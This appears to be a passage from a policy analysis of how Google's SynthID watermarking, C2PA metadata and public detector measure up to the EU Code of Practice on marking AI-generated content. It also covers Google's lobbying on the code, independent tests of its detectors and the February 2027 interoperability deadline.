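Google opposed obligations to do some things it already did voluntarily. It put both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks on images, and it let the public check for SynthID. Massin presents the signing as consistent with this existing work. Opposing the obligations doesn't necessarily contradict that work, because a company that adds two marks voluntarily can drop one when a better technique appears, or leave metadata out of a video format where it causes problems. Once it has promised to use both, it has to justify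 such decisions to a regulator, and the promise covers all products within the code's scope, not only those where the practice works well. But Google's own practice is evidence against any suggestion that two-layer marking of images is unworkable.

### What changed in the final code

The table compares Google's main requests on marking and detection with the second draft and the final code.

| Google's request | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 | Result |
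|---|---|---|---|
| Require only one layer of marking | At least two layers | Two for images, audio, video and text in files; one for free-form text and some closed products | Mostly refused |
| Remove the free detector or make it optional | Mandatory | Mandatory, but access for free-form text may be limited to experts | Mostly refused |
| Remove testing against attacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Refused |
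| Delete the encouragement of model-level marking | Encouraged | Encouraged | Refused |
| Delete the publicly readable watermark | Mandatory for images, audio and video | One of several options for interoperability | Granted as to the obligation |
| Delete detection from a fragment | Required where feasible | No such requirement, but marks must withstand cropping where feasible | Granted |
| Allow any outside supplier | Only suppliers that follow the code | No such restriction; a condition remains for test results | Mostly granted |
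| Drop local running or EU hosting of detectors | Mandatory | No such requirement | Granted |
| Drop confidence scores | Required where feasible | No such requirement | Granted |
| Allow companies to withdraw detectors | Hand over to authorities if withdrawn | Replace with an equal or better one, or hand over to authorities | Partly granted |

Some of Google's objections were practical, including its objection to the fragment rule. The drafters wanted people to be able to check part of a picture or recording without uploading all of it, to protect their privacy. Google gave the example of a user who pastes a generated picture into a larger collage. If someone else then checks a part of it that contains no generated material, the detector finds nothing, and that person may wrongly conclude that the whole collage is genuine.

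With the publicly readable watermark, any software could have identified which company's detector to use if the metadata was missing. Google objected that nobody had proved the technique at scale, and that the ordinary watermark was already a backup for lost metadata. But the ordinary watermark does not show a user which detector to try. The final code keeps the idea as an option, under the name "signpost".

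Google argued that marking at the model level produces weaker marks and lower-quality output than marking by the finished system. Its image watermark fits that view, because Google adds it to finished pictures. Its text watermark fits less well, because Google applies it while the model is generating the text, which the final code classes as model watermarking.

Some of the changes added to the burden on companies. The European Commission's final version bans signatories from selling or promoting tools designed to defeat the marks. Regulators, the media, researchers and civil society organisations must get free access to detectors, with no limit on the number of requests.

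The matches in the table do not show that Google caused the changes. Hundreds of participants and observers had commented on the first draft, and the drafters invited them to comment again on the second. Bontcheva and colleagues had also listed the technical details of marking, detection and interoperability as unfinished and asked for help with them. Much of this text would probably have changed even without Google's response.

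One change in wording is more suggestive of Google's influence. The second draft required companies that keep fingerprints or logs of their output to do so securely and in a way that protects privacy. Google wanted this commitment "confined to their own design and implementation of the system", so that it would not be responsible for its customers. The final code adds that the measure is "confined to the Signatory's own design and implementation of the AI system". The drafters may have taken the phrase from Google, although another participant could have proposed the same words.

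## What has Google signed, and do its products meet it?

Google announced on 24 July 2026 that it was signing the code, in a short post by Karen Massin, who heads its government affairs work with the EU institutions. Massin writes that the decision "aligns with" Google's work on C2PA and SynthID. She does not claim that SynthID alone satisfies Article 50, and under the code's two-layer rule, SynthID alone could not do so for most content.

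Much of the rest of the post is a complaint about regulatory complexity. Massin warns that adding more while the technology is still evolving "could contradict Europe's goals for competitiveness and simplification". According to the post, people will find it harder to get the context they need if overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures flood online content.

### One section out of two

The European Commission (2026) lists Google as a signatory of Section 1 but, as of 18 November 2026, not of Section 2, which covers visible labels. The Commission invites organisations that are both provider and deployer, as Google can be, to sign both sections (*Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026).

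Massin doesn't say why Google signed only Section 1. The complaint about labels may be one reason, since invisible marks don't clutter the screen. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are also listed only under Section 1. Google must still label its own deep fakes, whether or not it signs Section 2. It could withdraw its signature from Section 1 by letter, but it would then lose the benefits of signing.

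Most of the labels on Google's services concern other people's content. YouTube moved its AI labels to more prominent positions in May 2026, and PPC Land (2026) reports that C2PA metadata or a SynthID watermark triggers a label automatically. In practice, labelling has been patchy. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms. YouTube labelled roughly half of those posted there, while the best platforms labelled 67 per cent. For advertisements, Google introduced a label setting across five products in July 2026, but it reportedly leaves disclosure to advertisers and warns in its documentation that using the setting does not guarantee compliance. Article 50 also normally puts the duty on the advertiser, as the deployer.

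### What Google marks

Signatories must document how they comply and show the authorities that documentation on request, but they don't have to publish most of it. A lack of public evidence therefore doesn't prove that Google is breaking a commitment. The table shows how much an outsider can establish.

| Commitment in Section 1 | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | C2PA on images and videos from Google's advertising tools, and in a growing number of other services | Partly shown |
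| Watermark on images, audio and video | SynthID across Google's generators, except on some images such as flat logos | Shown |
| Watermark on longer text in the Gemini app | Google's own statement, which outsiders cannot check | Partly shown |
| Watermark on longer text through the API | A denial by Google staff, then a confirmation | Partly shown |
| Free public detector | Website for images, video and audio, open to everyone since October 2026 | Shown |
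| Unlimited detector access for media, researchers and others | Application form for journalists; API preview for selected partners | Not publicly shown |
| Expert access to text detection | No public or self-service tool | Not publicly shown |
| Deletion of submitted content | Website deletes uploads but keeps a signature of each for 24 hours | Partly shown |
| Digitally signed results | No public sign of them | Not publicly shown |

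The evidence that Google adds metadata is strongest for images. PPC Land reports that every image or video from Google's advertising tools carries both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark, whatever the advertiser chooses to display. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* noted in May 2026 that more and more Google applications were adding the metadata. There is less evidence for audio and for text in files, although the two-layer rule covers them too.

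Google's watermarking of media is well documented. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had marked 60,000 years of audio, in addition to its images and videos. One gap is that Google leaves some pictures unmarked to avoid visible flaws, and the code has no exception for them. Google could argue that the Act itself requires marking only as far as is technically feasible.

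Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May 2024 that it was watermarking the text people receive from Gemini's app and website. It was much less clear whether it also watermarked the text other companies get through the Gemini API, which lets their software use Google's models. The developer of a small European game asked about this on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. The game generates its scenes through the API, so the developer had to know whether they carried a mark.

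A member of Google's staff replied that API text had no watermark and that Google did not plan one. In August 2026 the same person corrected this, saying that API text was watermarked, as was text from Google AI Studio, Google's website for developers. Other developers then asked when the marking had begun, and whether it also covered structured output and models on Google's cloud service. Google later replied without giving dates for individual models. It referred the developers to its cloud documentation and added that forum replies are not legal advice.

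This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the developers than for Google, because the developers are responsible for marking their products' output. The game's developer could rely on Google's watermark, but found no trace of it in the data the API returned and had no tool to detect it in the text.

### What people can check

Before October 2026, most people could check a file for Google's watermark only by uploading it to Gemini, Search or Chrome. Google reserved a separate website, the SynthID Detector, for selected testers. On 7 October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the site's public launch. Rijo reports that it accepts 20 file formats and tells users whether it has detected a watermark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark. The site's FAQ warns that a negative result doesn't rule out AI, and that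 in very rare cases the detector reports a watermark in content that never had one.

The site meets the core of the commitment to provide a public detector. Users have to sign in, and Google sets daily limits and bans automated bulk checks. The code encourages such limits but exempts the media, researchers and some other groups from them. A newsroom that wanted to check thousands of pictures on election night would need another way to do it.

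The known alternatives don't obviously provide one. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives the Gemini app's quota as about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files in 24 hours. Journalists could apply for access to the website through Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, but Google DeepMind promised a response only to eligible applicants who were selected. Google has also built a detection API for other companies' software. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) names Shutterstock, Snap and Canva among the partners testing it. Google may have made more generous private arrangements.

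Text detection is the clearest gap. In the forum thread, Google said there was "no public or self-service tool" for checking text from its hosted models. The website does not accept text, and the open-source detector cannot check this text without Google's keys. Google was developing text support for its detection API but had no release date to share.

The code lets Google withhold its text detector from the general public, but guarantees access to verified experts. Google's statement doesn't rule out giving those experts access privately, but if they can't get it, Google falls short of the code. The website also seems to cover fewer types of content than it once did. *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025) reported that Google presented the original version as able to identify text too.

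It is less clear whether Google's treatment of uploads meets the code. According to Rijo, the website deletes each file once it has returned the result, but keeps a "media signature" of it for 24 hours. The code requires companies to delete the content immediately, but lets them keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited period to prevent abuse. A signature might serve that purpose by letting Google notice someone who submits slightly altered copies of one picture to find out how to remove its watermark. But a signature of a person's photograph reveals more than a traffic log entry, and the AI Office may have to decide whether it still counts as minimal data.

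Under the code, users can also ask for a digitally signed record of a result, with a timestamp and a hash of the file. A journalist could later use the record to prove what the detector reported about a disputed picture. There is no public sign that Google's website offers such records.

### How the detectors did in independent tests

In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, examined 13 companies that offer generative AI, including Google. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the rest, only one had a detector that recognised every image made by its own AI tool. EU law still gave existing systems until December to comply, but a California law with a similar requirement already applied.

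A test by The Intercept (2026) in January showed that a chatbot can give inconsistent results when checking files. Its reporters uploaded to Gemini a picture posted by the White House of a woman crying, though she was not crying in an earlier copy of the photograph. Gemini reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the picture and in a cropped, re-encoded version, but later gave contradictory answers about the same image. Since the picture had not changed, the fault probably lay in how Gemini ran or reported the check, not in the watermark. A website that gives one of two fixed answers should be less prone to such contradictions.

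The European Broadcasting Union (2026) reports that SynthID missed a Google-generated image when somebody photographed it on a screen. Under the final code, marks should survive ordinary operations, including filming a screen, as far as technically feasible. One miss is weak evidence of how often this happens, and the documents Rijo examined give no accuracy rates. The marking duty has applied to Google's older systems only since 2 December, so auditors have had almost no time to test them under the full rules.

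### Who else uses SynthID

Massin names five partners, but they have adopted SynthID to very different degrees. OpenAI has gone furthest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company began adding the watermark to images in May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata, and extended it to audio in July. In October, OpenAI announced that it would also mark text in the EU, but the announcement didn't specify whether it would use SynthID. OpenAI also runs a public verification tool that checks for both the watermark and the metadata, but only covers content from OpenAI.

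NVIDIA's use is narrower. *SynthID Detector*, Google's May 2025 announcement of the original website, mentions videos from NVIDIA's Cosmos, a family of models that simulate physical environments. Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which generates voices, had joined by May 2026. Google's detector recognises Kakao's content, but ElevenLabs was not among the four companies on the website when it opened to the public. Google DeepMind lists Apple as coming "soon".

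Other large developers use their own marking systems. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic built a text watermark for Claude models released from 2 August. The watermark works by slightly favouring certain words. Meta marks its images with a system called Content Seal, according to the EBU.

There is a good case for fewer watermarks. Few people will try several detectors, let alone one for each of the 103 signatories of Section 1. A small company may also get a more robust mark from Google than it could develop itself. Thomson and colleagues criticised the lack of a unified system in 2025, when Google's detector worked mainly on Google's own content. The website's wider coverage partly addresses this criticism, at least for media from companies that adopt SynthID.

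But wider adoption makes dependence on Google a more serious concern. PPC Land points out that because the image decoder is private, a person who wants to check a picture has to give it to Google. A reporter with a confidential photograph might reasonably refuse. If somebody learns to remove SynthID reliably, the partners' marks could fail along with Google's. Google itself warned during the drafting about depending on a few techniques.

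Google responds to demands for openness with its researchers' security argument. That argument is a good reason to keep the decoder secret, but a weaker reason for Google to be the one holding it, because an independent body could run the detector under the same secrecy.

### The February 2027 deadline

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make it easier to use different companies' watermark detectors together. The code lists four ways to do this, and each signatory must implement at least one.

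A company can support a common access method, a standard interface that lets software send a file to the right detector and read the result. Google's detection API could become part of such a system. But it was still in private preview for images when Google described it on the forum, and an interface that only Google used would not be an industry standard.

Alternatively, a company can add a signpost, which is a publicly readable pointer to the right detector. Google opposed the signpost in the second draft. SynthID's image watermark would not work as a signpost on its own, because only someone with access to the decoder can read its payload. Google would have to add a second mark or use another mechanism that the public can read.

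A shared detector run by a consortium of signatories is the option closest to what Google already has. PPC Land suggests that Google's partnerships could satisfy it if the arrangement is neutral between its members and open to others. But the code calls for a consortium of signatories, and of the five partners that Massin names, only OpenAI is on the Commission's November list. The code also requires that all other signatories, including small companies, be able to join, and that the detector recognise the members' content and work with other detection tools. If Meta wanted to join without giving up Content Seal, Google's website would arguably have to read that watermark too.

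The last option is any other solution that achieves comparable interoperability between signatories. Google could argue under this option that SynthID is enough if it is widely used, though the AI Office would have to accept that a network of private partnerships is comparable to an open one. PPC Land has also reported that Google cited its partnerships as how it would meet the February requirement. Massin's post calls the tools "interoperable" but mentions neither the deadline nor any of the four options.

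Text would remain a problem even if the AI Office accepted the website as a shared detector. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all announced watermarks or other marking for text, but Google's website checks only images, video and audio.
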